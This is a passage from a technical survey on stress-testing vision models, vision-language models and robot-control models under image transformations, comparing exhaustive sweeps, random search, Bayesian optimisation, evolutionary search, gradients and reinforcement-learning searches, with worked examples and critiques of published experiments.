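Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, give a newer example from a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered yes for the original picture and no after they moved it two pixels to the left. As they moved it further, the model's confidence swung widely instead of staying near 50%, so this was not just a borderline case. Their main test moved pictures in steps of four pixels, so it did not include a two-pixel shift.

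*Alias-Free ViT* shows that testing on a grid can overstate the robustness of a network designed for the shifts on that grid. One network it tests, XCiT-Small-APS, is designed to give the same answer after any cyclic (wrap-around) shift of whole pixels. On a grid of whole-pixel shifts, its worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 81.3%, the same as on unaltered images. On a grid of half-pixel shifts, it fell to 78.2%. A smaller version fell from 68.4% to 62.9%. Moving a real camera can shift the image by any fraction of a pixel, so the whole-pixel result is too optimistic.

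Some transformations need to be tested at far fewer settings. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how JPEG compression affects CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can be treated as a point in space. The researchers measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the points for all compressed versions of a picture. Five evenly spaced quality settings gave almost the full radius, whereas random sampling needed about 20.

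Evenly spaced settings have an advantage here because they always include the strongest and weakest compression, whose embeddings probably lie furthest apart. Five settings might still miss an error at an intermediate quality, because the radius measures how far the embedding moves, not whether the label changes.

Pei and colleagues found that blur and brightness affected MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, in different ways. When they blurred one photograph by averaging the pixels in a square box, nearly every box wider than six pixels changed the classifier's answer. For a transformation like this, testing the strongest setting is almost enough. When they changed brightness, the values that caused errors followed no obvious pattern, so a few widely spaced values would be a poor test.

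These findings suggest using fine steps for geometry and brightness and coarse ones for blur and compression. For the road-sign classifier, a tester could try all 21 whole-degree angles, all 13 × 13 whole-pixel shifts, ten brightness factors, four amounts of blur and three JPEG qualities. That makes 425,880 combinations, fewer than the million from giving every parameter ten values, even though the angles and shifts are tested in finer steps.

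### Reducing a continuous range to a finite list

Some continuous ranges produce only a finite number of different pictures, so a tester can try them all. Pei and colleagues used this in a program called VeriVis. When VeriVis rotates an image, it moves each pixel to the nearest whole position instead of blending neighbouring pixels.

When an image rotates by an angle θ, a pixel 16 places to the right of the centre moves vertically by 16 sin θ places. Below about 1.8°, this is less than half a place, so rounding puts the pixel back where it started. Its vertical position changes again at about 5.4°, and its horizontal position first changes at about 14.4°. VeriVis calculates the angles at which each pixel's position changes and merges them into one sorted list of critical values. The image doesn't change between neighbouring values, so testing the list covers every angle in the range.

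Brightness is simpler because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 10.2 to all of them gives the same picture as adding 10. The table shows the number of critical values for images 224 pixels wide, and the average time VeriVis took to test one image on VGG-19.

| Change | Range | Critical values | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 5 seconds |
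| Shift, in two directions | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 9 seconds |
| Multiplying contrast | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 4 minutes |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 12 minutes |
| Shear (slanting the image) | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 31 minutes |

Engstrom and colleagues' grid has only three angles between −2° and 2°. Pei and colleagues found that ResNet-50's prediction changed at about 9,800 of the 95,496 critical angles, averaged over ten photographs. A tilt of under two degrees is hardly visible, so a tester would want to know about these failures. Some may come from the test code, though, because moving pixels to whole-number positions makes edges jagged.

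VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many failing brightness values as a gradient search. Counting failures favours a method that tries every value, even though an attacker needs only one failure. Still, the result fits the evidence that gradient searches miss most of the failures a sweep finds.

The method only partly avoids the limits of a grid. Most image software blends neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture, so even a tiny change of angle can alter some pixel values slightly, which makes the list of different pictures much longer. The list also grows with image size. For pictures 299 pixels wide, the same four degrees contain 225,552 critical angles.

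Combining transformations multiplies their numbers of settings. Rotation and shift over the small ranges in the table give 95,496 × 400, or about 38 million combinations, which would take nearly 11 hours per photograph at 1,000 images a second. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet limits are much wider, and contain roughly 8 billion combinations if critical angles are about equally dense up to 30°. Trying them all would take three months per photograph at the same speed. When every combination can be tried, the result is a guarantee for that photograph and that transformation code. Mathematical certificates can sometimes give a guarantee without trying each combination.

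### How current models perform

Models from 2025 and 2026 still fail under simple transformations, even though most tests of these models apply only one transformation at a time. Combining transformations would probably produce more errors.

*Alias-Free ViT* reports accuracy under a full sweep of whole-pixel shifts on ImageNet. XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and the smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. A version of XCiT-Small redesigned to tolerate shifts fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but it required more computation. A change of architecture can therefore remove almost all of the weakness to this kind of shift. However, the shifts were cyclic, which makes the test easier than a real camera movement.

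Liu and colleagues tested models from two widely used families, CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, with nine common image changes, including blur, fog, noise and compression. These changes often shifted the models' embeddings a lot. Imitating a view through rough glass reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on one of these models by 9.4%. Among CLIP models of similar size, the vision transformers were consistently more stable than the convolutional networks.

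Large rotations cause bigger losses. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2 for segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell from 0.762 on upright pictures to 0.456 after a quarter turn. A vertical flip reduced it to 0.476, while a wrap-around shift made almost no difference. A quarter turn is outside the limits for a road-sign camera but normal for a satellite image or a photograph from a phone held sideways.

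Singhal and colleagues likewise found that CLIP mislabels objects seen from unusual viewpoints. They attribute the errors to its training photographs, in which most objects are upright and well lit.

Vision-language models also change their answers when a picture is shifted or rotated. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models, questions about 560 pictures. A single sideways shift of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, but 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that did so. For Gemini, the figures were 7% and 17%. Rotating by 30° one way or the other changed at least one answer on 15% of the pictures for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini. These figures include any switches from a wrong answer to the right one.

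A changed answer can be correct. For example, rotating a picture may change whether a squirrel in it is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated questions that depend on direction from those that do not. Answers to the direction-dependent questions changed much more often, but many answers to the other questions changed too. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) made a similar check with changes to light and image quality, which cannot move anything in the picture, and found that they changed answers at comparable rates.

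A small sweep can also help identify possible errors when the right answer is unknown. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of one set of questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88% on the questions where none of the changes to the picture altered its answer, which made up 71% of the set.

Newer models do well on some tests of rotation and poorly on others. In the rotated-copy test of *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7% of the time. On single handwritten characters from 50 scripts, they scored about 76% and 77%, where guessing would score 50%. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell which of four ways a picture is turned, and reports that even this is difficult for leading models. The lower scores on handwritten characters suggest that good results on photographs may not carry over to symbols, although neither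 task is classification. Anyone testing a classifier of road signs or printed codes should therefore run the sweep on those images.

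## Simple searches to run before reinforcement learning

When there are too many settings to test them all, a tester can draw settings at random, fit a statistical model to past trials, evolve new settings from good ones or follow gradients. Free software exists for all of these methods. A reinforcement-learning agent is only worth building if it finds more failures than these methods do with the same number of queries.

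### How many random draws it takes

Random search draws a value for every transformation parameter from its range, queries the classifier and repeats. Let p be the share of settings that fool the model on a given image. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If a fifth of the settings fool the model, ten random draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the fraction is p, a 95% chance of finding an error takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) draws, which is close to 3/p when p is small. The times below assume 1,000 images a second.

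| Share of settings that fool the model | Chance of a hit in 10 draws | Draws for a 95% chance | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 14 | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 29,956 | 30 seconds |

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if extra parameters make p smaller. The monograph *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example. Suppose a draw succeeds when three particular parameters each fall in the right half of their range. Then p is 1/8, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, whether the space has three parameters or thirty. If six parameters have to fall in the right half, p is 1/64 and the same chance requires 191 draws.

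Because p differs between images, a few draws per image can give a misleading score for a whole test set. Suppose half the images fail at 20% of settings and the other half at 0.4%, so the true worst-case accuracy is zero. The measured worst-case accuracy would be about 53% with ten draws per image, 33% with a hundred and 1% with a thousand.

A tester can see how worst-case accuracy falls with more random draws without running a separate experiment for each number of draws. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, ran 256 random trials and regrouped them as 32 experiments of eight trials, 64 of four, and so on, to show how results improve with more trials. Regrouping 256 draws per image in the same way gives the worst-of-8, worst-of-64 and worst-of-256 accuracy. If accuracy is still falling at 256, the tester needs more draws.

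Random draws can also cluster by chance. With two parameters, four draws land in four different quarters of the space only about 9% of the time. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this clustering. For ten trials, it divides each parameter's range into ten slices and places exactly one trial in each slice. Sobol sequences also spread trials evenly, and a tester can add more trials later. The evidence that such methods help is mixed. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* cites experiments in which evenly spread sequences consistently did better than plain random draws, whereas an earlier survey, *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), found no clear advantage. A tester loses little by using these methods, since they add almost no work.

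### Random draws against a grid of the same size

With nine trials and two parameters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of each parameter, while nine random draws test nine values of each. If only one parameter affects the result, six of the grid's nine trials repeat values of that parameter. The gap widens as parameters are added. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six parameters, where a grid tests about two values per parameter and random search tests 60.

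The road-sign test also has six transformation parameters. Suppose the classifier misreads one sign at any rotation between 3° and 5°, whatever the other settings. A 64-point grid that uses the two ends of each range tests only −10° and 10°, so it misses the error. The failing band covers a tenth of the rotation range, so 64 random draws have a 99.9% chance of finding it.

Bergstra and Bengio tested the idea on hyper-parameters, the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate. Only a few hyper-parameters mattered on most of their datasets, but which ones mattered differed between datasets, so no single grid would have been efficient for all of them. In a space of 32 hyper-parameters, random search matched an expert's mixture of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets and beat it on one. They concluded that random search is the natural baseline for judging more adaptive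 methods.

The same probably holds for images, since blur may decide whether a classifier can read a speed limit, while rotation matters more for an arrow. However, random draws lose this advantage when an error requires every parameter to take a particular value, because p is tiny. Bergstra and Bengio also consider grids reliable for one or two parameters. With random search, a tester can add trials or discard failed ones at any time, whereas refining a grid means planning a new one.

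### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Random search ignores its own results. Bayesian optimisation uses them to choose the next trial, in rounds of fitting, choosing and testing.

Suppose a tester has rotated a photograph by 0°, 12° and 25° and measured losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The program first fits a model to these results, often a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted loss μ and an uncertainty σ for every angle. The uncertainty is small near angles already tried and large far from them. The program then scores possible angles by expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial should beat the best loss so far, b:

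**EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ**

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. If the model predicts a loss of 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.1 at 13°, and 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.6 at −20°, the expected improvements are 0.07 and 0.12. The program therefore tries −20°, even though the predicted loss there is lower. If the classifier's actual loss at −20° is 1.5, the program adds that result to its data, refits the model and probably searches nearby for higher losses.

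Bayesian optimisation takes time to choose each trial. The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of past trials, and *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* reports that it starts to become intractable after a few thousand. The basic method also runs one trial at a time, while random search can test hundreds of images at once on a graphics card. Even without that advantage, if a trial takes a thousandth of a second and choosing the next one takes a tenth of a second, random search runs about a hundred trials for each one that Bayesian optimisation runs. Bayesian optimisation is therefore better suited to slow or expensive trials.

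A Gaussian process with expected improvement works best on smooth functions. If a classifier fails only after a one-pixel shift, the function is not smooth, and a trial two pixels away gives no information about the failure.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a version that takes less compute. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes a program that starts with random trials and sorts them into a better group, such as the top 15%, and a worse group. It estimates how densely each group fills each part of the search space. It then draws candidates from the better group's distribution and tests the one with the highest ratio of better-group density to worse-group density. Watanabe notes that TPE tends to search near past successes, so it may miss separate classifier failures elsewhere.

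### FLARE's search for harmful spotlights

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), whose first author is a different Watanabe, used TPE in FLARE, a system that looks for spotlight settings that make robots fail. FLARE tests vision-language-action models rather than classifiers. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The search is similar, with six transformation parameters: the light's hue, saturation, colour value, intensity, height and beam angle.

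For each setting, FLARE compares the arm's path under the spotlight with its path under normal light. The score is the average distance between the two paths, plus twice the distance between their end points, plus 5 if the task fails. FLARE averages the score over several tasks to find one spotlight that disrupts them all. Each search ran 300 trials, the first 50 of them random, and took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card. Each trial therefore took about 48 seconds to nearly three minutes, so the time TPE spends choosing settings hardly matters.

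The researchers tested SmolVLA, a small open model, on three suites of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 500 attempts per suite.

| Task suite | Success in normal light | Success with random spotlights | Success with FLARE's spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |

In the worst case, the arm strayed 115.5 cm from its normal path. FLARE's spotlights also cut the success rate of a larger model, OpenVLA, from 84.0% to 1.6% on the first suite, and to about 11% and 10% on the other two.

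These results show that the models are fragile, but not that Bayesian optimisation was needed to reveal this. The random baseline used a new spotlight for each attempt, so it measures the average effect of a random light. A fair comparison would have drawn 300 random settings, scored each one as FLARE did and kept the worst. Since the average random light already left success at 7.8% on one suite, the worst of 300 might well have reached zero too. When Watanabe and colleagues removed each part of the score in turn, success was still 0% every time.

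They also trained a model on images with randomly altered colours. FLARE's spotlight then barely affected it in simulation, but the model had largely stopped using colour. On a real arm in normal light, it chose and moved the correct one of two differently coloured balls in 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the original model. When the researchers kept hue fixed during training and varied only the other properties, the success rate was 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The limits on hue therefore matter for retraining as well as for the search.

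### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of settings and improves it over several generations. Suppose one setting rotates a road sign by 8° with little blur, and another rotates it by −2° with strong blur. If both produce a high loss, selection keeps them as parents and drops weaker settings. Crossover could then combine the 8° rotation from one with the strong blur from the other, and mutation could randomly change the rotation slightly, to 8.6°. The program queries the classifier with the new settings and selects again. The search needs no gradient or statistical model, and it can test a whole generation at once.

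*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, to search over ten camera parameters in rendered scenes. CMA-ES draws each generation of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then reshapes the distribution around the most successful ones. The search started from a correctly classified image and stopped at the first error or after 15 rounds. Small changes to the camera were enough to cause errors. CMA-ES is well suited to losses that are not smooth, which Gaussian processes have difficulty modeling.

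Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, evolved changes to pixels instead of transformation settings. The method always keeps the best image, and the number of queries is at most the number of generations times the population size. When each pixel could change by up to 6/255, it fooled ResNet-50 on all 200 ImageNet photographs tested, with a median of 211 queries. When pixels could change by up to 24/255, the median was a single query. The search starts from images with random stripes, so at this larger limit the stripes alone fooled the network on most photographs, before any evolution. Some errors attributed to an elaborate search can therefore be ones that its random starting points would have found alone.

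*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared evolution with random search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning as ways to find a sequence of existing attacks, each starting from the image the previous one had produced. In the main experiment, every position in the sequence could hold one of six pixel-level attacks or no attack, each with eight possible strengths and eight possible numbers of steps. This gave about 90 million possible sequences of three. The evolutionary method, NSGA-II, started with 20 random sequences and added ten in each of up to 40 generations, so it tried up to about 420. It favoured sequences that caused many errors with few gradient computations.

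The target was a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist pixel-level changes. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Search method | Accuracy left | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 100 trials | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| Evolutionary search | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy by only 0.65 percentage points more than random search, and it took about fifteen times as long if the random search used one graphics card. At the same pace, random search could have tried 900 sequences in the three days that the evolutionary search took, so the comparison is unfair to random search. The comparison between reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation is fair, because both had the same search time, and Bayesian optimisation did better. The reinforcement-learning agent,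 a recurrent network like AutoAugment's, was at a disadvantage because it had to produce only one sequence for all images and so could not reuse what it learned on new ones.

Mao and colleagues also searched for sequences that combine ordinary transformations, including fog, blur, rotation and shifts, with a pixel-level attack. Two defended classifiers that distinguish birds from bicycles were nearly 100% accurate under each change alone. Their accuracy fell to around zero under the sequences the search found, such as fog applied twice followed by the pixel-level attack.

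### When gradients are worth using

Computing a gradient takes about as long as two or three queries, regardless of the number of parameters. Without a gradient, a searcher can estimate the slope by slightly changing each parameter in turn, which takes one query for the starting point and one more for each parameter. A search over six parameters needs only seven queries this way, so a gradient saves little time, but it saves a great deal in a search over the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image.

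Gradients are therefore most useful for transformations with dozens or more continuous parameters, such as a flexible warp that moves many points of the image separately. They can also help with a few smooth colour settings, as in Hsiung and colleagues' search over chains. They work poorly for rotations and shifts, where ten random draws did better than 200 gradient steps. They are also difficult to use with JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, so a tiny change in quality usually has no effect and the gradient is zero.

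Some defences hide the gradient without removing the errors, which can make a fragile model look robust. Lapid and colleagues point out that hidden gradients do not affect their method, because it uses only the model's scores. A tester can check for the problem by starting gradient steps from the worst few of 100 random draws and comparing the results with a purely random search given the same total computing time. If random search finds as many errors, the gradients are not helping.

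### Choosing a search

For the road-sign classifier, 1,000 random draws on each of 1,000 signs take about 17 minutes. They have at least a 95% chance of finding an error on any given sign that fails at 0.3% of settings or more. The tester can then run an evolutionary search on the signs where the draws found no error, starting from the draws with the highest loss. A learning agent should be tested on the same signs with the same limits, and its query count should include the queries used to train it. All the methods involve chance, so the tester should repeat each one with several random seeds.

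If the model returns only labels, most adaptive methods have too little information to improve a transformation setting for one image. These methods can still search for one setting that causes errors on many images, because the share of 100 images that the model misclassifies gives a graded score.

The boundaries in the table are rough.

| Method | Number of parameters | Query budget for one search | Access to the model |
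|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 1 to 3 | Hundreds to thousands | Labels |
| Random or evenly spread draws | Any number, unless failures are extremely rare | 10 to 30,000 | Labels |
| Bayesian optimisation | 2 to 20 | 50 to 1,000, when each trial is slow or expensive | Confidences or another graded score |
| Evolutionary search | 5 to several hundred | Hundreds to tens of thousands, in batches | Confidences or another graded score |
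| Gradient steps | Dozens or more, all continuous | Tens to hundreds of steps | Weights, and a differentiable transformation |

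## Learning which settings to try on one image

A reinforcement-learning agent can keep a policy instead of the population of good settings that an evolutionary search keeps. The policy here is a set of adjustable probabilities from which the agent draws complete settings. After each batch of trials, the agent raises the probability of settings that hurt the classifier's performance and lowers the probability of the others, so its later draws concentrate on settings the classifier handles poorly.

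The adversarial examiner of Shu and colleagues searches over the lighting and camera settings in a rendered scene, starting over for each object.

### How the examiner draws a setting

The policy is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Each transformation parameter can take one of 100 evenly spaced values. The network first outputs a probability for each possible strength of a lamp, and the program samples one strength from this distribution. The program feeds that value back into the network, which outputs probabilities for the next parameter, and repeats this until the setting is complete. The memory lets each choice depend on all the earlier ones.

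Blender, a 3D rendering program, then renders the image, and the classifier outputs a confidence for each class. The reward is the loss, which Shu and colleagues define here as minus the confidence in the true class. The reward therefore rises as the classifier does worse. If the confidence falls from 90% to 10%, for example, the reward rises from −0.9 to −0.1.

The network learns by policy gradient, a method that needs no gradient through the renderer or the classifier. If P(s) is the probability that the policy draws setting s, R is the reward and b is a baseline (a typical reward to compare against), then

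**change in weights = step size × average over the batch of (R − b) × ∇ log P(s)**

∇ log P(s) is the direction to change the policy's weights to make s more likely. Multiplying it by R − b gives an update that makes settings more likely if they scored above the baseline and less likely if they scored below it.

### One update by hand

Suppose the policy has only one choice, between bright and dim light. It holds a score of 0 for each, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.5 each. It draws each level once. Bright light earns a reward of 0.9 and dim light earns 0.1. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 leaves +0.4 for bright light and −0.4 for dim light.

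With softmax, making an option more likely means raising its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowering each other option's score in proportion to that other option's probability. The bright draw therefore changes the bright score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the dim draw changes it by −0.4 × −0.5 = 0.2. The average is 0.2, so with a step size of 1 the bright score becomes 0.2 and, by the same arithmetic, the dim score becomes −0.2. The new probability of bright light is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60.

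The baseline matters when the draws are unlucky. A quarter of the time, both draws are dim and both earn 0.1. Subtracting the mean reward then leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas without the subtraction the update raises the probability of dim light to 0.525 simply because dim light was drawn.

Shu and colleagues' formula has no baseline and their rewards are never positive, so each draw makes the setting it tried less likely. The decrease is large if the classifier was confident and almost zero if the setting fooled it. The policy therefore learns mostly by elimination, which is slow when each parameter has 100 values. This may partly explain why their agent made almost no progress in its first 100 steps.

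### Nine choices instead of a table

Nine parameters with 100 values each have 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to store a probability for each. The examiner makes nine choices among 100 options each, so it computes only 900 probabilities to draw a setting. Since P(s) is the product of the nine chosen probabilities, log P(s) is a sum of nine terms, and one reward updates the probabilities for all nine choices. A single reward can't show which choice caused an error, but the effect of irrelevant choices tends to average out over many batches.

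The policy can represent combinations of settings because each choice depends on earlier ones. Suppose a classifier misclassifies a bowl only when it is seen from below in bright light or from above in dim light. If a policy chose light and viewpoint independently, giving each option probability 0.5, half its draws would cause no error. The recurrent network can choose the light first and then the viewpoint that goes with it, so every draw causes an error and the policy keeps sampling both failing combinations.

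The order of the parameters might have affected the result. Shu and colleagues tried putting the camera parameters before the lighting ones, and the last 50 pictures of a lamp showed the same weaknesses. This is only weak evidence that the order doesn't matter, because the comparison was visual and covered one kind of object.

This design saves memory, but the agent still has to search. The policy improves only if some of its early draws score better than others. If a classifier failed on only one isolated combination of settings out of 10¹⁸, the agent would almost certainly never draw it.

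### The ShapeNet experiment

Shu and colleagues used ShapeNet, a collection of 51,190 3D models in 55 classes. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet34, on ten rendered pictures of each object. Twelve factors determined each picture: three angles and a strength for the sun, four parameters for a lamp, and four for the camera. During the search, they fixed the sun's angles at random values and let the agent control the other nine factors.

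The experiment used one object per class, the one the classifier recognised most confidently, and included Bayesian optimisation for comparison. The table shows mean confidence in the true class, so lower figures mean a more damaging search.

| Classifier | Search | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
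| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

Bayesian optimisation was well ahead after 100 steps, but by 500 steps reinforcement learning had overtaken it by a wide margin. Some classes were much easier to disguise than others. Barrels and bowls were easy, while aeroplanes, which have distinctive features from every angle, were harder.

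### What a step costs

The table compares the methods by number of steps, but reinforcement learning probably renders far more pictures per step than Bayesian optimisation. The reinforcement-learning agent used a batch size of 32. If it rendered 32 pictures per step, it used 16,000 pictures for each object, compared with about 500 for Bayesian optimisation.

Shu and colleagues do not say outright that the agent tries 32 settings per step, and their outline of the procedure shows only one. However, two details suggest 32. First, in an example with a lamp, they report success rates of 65.6%, 28.1% and 0% as the search proceeds, which match 21, 9 and 0 out of 32. Second, if the agent tried one setting per step and updated after every 32, it would have made only 15 updates in 500 steps. At its learning rate of 0.001, each update moves a weight by roughly 0.001 at most, so 15 updates are too few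 to explain a fall from 64% to 2%.

If so, the agent had reached only about step 16 after 500 pictures and had learned almost nothing. With the same number of pictures, Bayesian optimisation had finished its run and cut AlexNet's confidence to 25%, so it is much better on that budget. The experiment doesn't show which method is better at 16,000 pictures. That is more than a Gaussian process can practically handle, while each of the agent's learning steps takes the same amount of computation however long the search runs.

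The difference matters most when rendering is slow. If each picture took one second to render, 16,000 pictures for each of 55 objects would take about ten days, while 500 per object would take under eight hours.

The scoring may also favour reinforcement learning. The formula defines the score as the highest loss over the search space, but the procedure returns the loss at the last step. A trained policy repeats its most harmful settings, so the loss at its last step is close to the highest it found. Bayesian optimisation is designed to try settings whose effects are uncertain, so its last trial may be much less harmful than an earlier one.

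The evaluation also lacks a random-search baseline that keeps its worst result. For the lamp in the example, the classifier was right on about 80% of random pictures, so 14 random draws would have had a 95% chance of finding an error. With 16,000 draws, the chance is at least as high for any object that the classifier gets wrong at 1 in 5,300 settings or more. Random search might therefore have matched the agent at finding a single failure per object. The agent adds a policy whose draws nearly all produce errors, which describes a region of failure rather than a single point.

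### Whether the objects were still recognisable

Shu and colleagues assumed that images within their limits would keep their correct labels, but they don't report checking this with people. The limits were wide, with the sun's strength running from 0 to 5, camera angles that included directly above and directly below, and a fivefold range of camera distances. The agent's search showed that the classifier was vulnerable to strong light on the lamp, and they describe this light as within a reasonable range. Nobody has established whether every object was still recognisable under the most extreme lighting.

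The viewpoint results are more clearly open to doubt, because people might also confuse some of the pictures. Shu and colleagues explain the weakness on barrels and bowls by noting that both look like generic round shapes from below. If people can't tell them apart either, the classifier's answer is hardly an error, and the final figure of 2.3% may include pictures that no classifier could be expected to label correctly. Having people label the last 50 pictures from each search, mixed with random ones, would show whether it does.

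### A planted weakness and smaller training sets

A tester can also check a search by planting a weakness for it to find. Shu and colleagues trained a ResNet34 only on pictures taken from within 30° above or below the object's level, then let the agent use any elevation. As expected, the errors for a can formed two large groups, views from the top and views from the bottom. But two-thirds of the available elevations lay outside the training range, so a few random draws would have exposed the same weakness. A planted weakness covering at most 1% of the settings would test the agent better.

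Another experiment varied the number of training pictures per object and ran each search for 200 steps. With ten pictures, ResNet34's mean confidence under the reinforcement-learning agent was 63.8%. It fell to 57.4% with five, 35.1% with two and 18.9% with one. Under Bayesian optimisation, the corresponding figures were 49.8%, 43.1%, 22.2% and 10.9%.

They conclude, plausibly, that the amount and variety of training data matter for robustness. But each network trained for the same number of passes through its data, so a network with a tenth of the pictures also received about a tenth of the training. They also don't report these networks' starting confidences, so some of the drop may be a general loss of accuracy. They did not retrain a network on the failures the agent found, and suggest this as future work.

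Reversing the sign of the reward makes the same program look for the picture that is easiest to classify instead. For one piano, it found a setting where the classifier was 100% confident. This could help someone who controls the camera and lighting, for instance on a factory line.

### Faces with 62 parameters

*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to face verification, in which a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. The policy draws each parameter from a bell curve and learns where to centre it, so it doesn't need a preset list of values to choose from. Training also subtracts a baseline from the reward. The policy controls 62 parameters: 30 for the shape of a synthetic face, 30 for its skin texture, and two for the direction of the head.

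They ran the search 100 times with up to 200 iterations each, stopping at the first error. In 51 runs it found a face that one network failed to match with itself. Random optimisation, a simpler search, found one in 7 of 100 runs. On three other networks, the agent found errors in 42 to 66 runs and random optimisation in 4 to 27. This is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the ShapeNet experiment, because random optimisation also adapts to its results and both methods had the same number of runs.

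The comparison with random sampling is less convincing. The agent found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations (0.41%), while uniform random sampling found one in 1,000. Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a 400% gain in efficiency. But one failure in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, and each of the agent's iterations may test several faces. When they drew the parameters from a wide bell curve instead, random sampling found failures 0.7% of the time, more often than the agent did. About a third of that curve's values would fall outside the limits unless the program clipped them, so it may have produced more extreme faces.

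They also mapped the region around a failure. Starting from a failing setting, their program tests neighbouring settings on a grid, keeps those that also fail, and repeats the process from each. With two parameters, this outlined a connected area of errors in one network and found none in the others. A tester can do the same after any search, including a random one, although the number of grid points grows quickly with more parameters.

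### Collapse onto a few settings

A reinforcement-learning agent can collapse, which means it repeats one failure and stops looking for others. If every batch in the worked example again contained one bright and one dim draw, ten updates would raise the probability of bright light to 98%. The policy would then try dim light about once in 55 draws and might never discover that dim light causes worse errors from another angle.

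A high failure count can hide a search that has narrowed to a few settings. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) trained an agent to choose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation. The agent found 499 failures on AlexNet and 109 on the more accurate EfficientNet, while random search found 33 and 13. But the agent's choices were less varied. On AlexNet, their entropy, a measure of how evenly a search spreads its choices, was 5.69 bits, compared with 6.92 for random search. These values are equivalent to spreading choices evenly over about 52 and 121 settings.

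The lower entropy is a drawback for a tester who wants a full list of weaknesses, although Sagar and colleagues treat it as a sign that the agent is more certain of its discoveries. Trying all 125 settings would take only 125 queries per photograph and would miss no weakness among them. The researchers report that Bayesian optimisation tended to get stuck on poor solutions in larger spaces. They ran their own agent with up to 15,625 settings, which is still few enough to try them all.

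Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, measured the trade-off between failure rate and variety. Their agent learns to ask questions that a vision-language model gets wrong, without altering the image. When they rewarded the agent only for valid questions that the model answered wrongly, the model failed on 66.7% of the questions, but the agent kept reusing a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". When they also rewarded variety, the failure rate fell to 47.6%, but the search was more useful because the number of distinct skills tested rose from 108 to 126.

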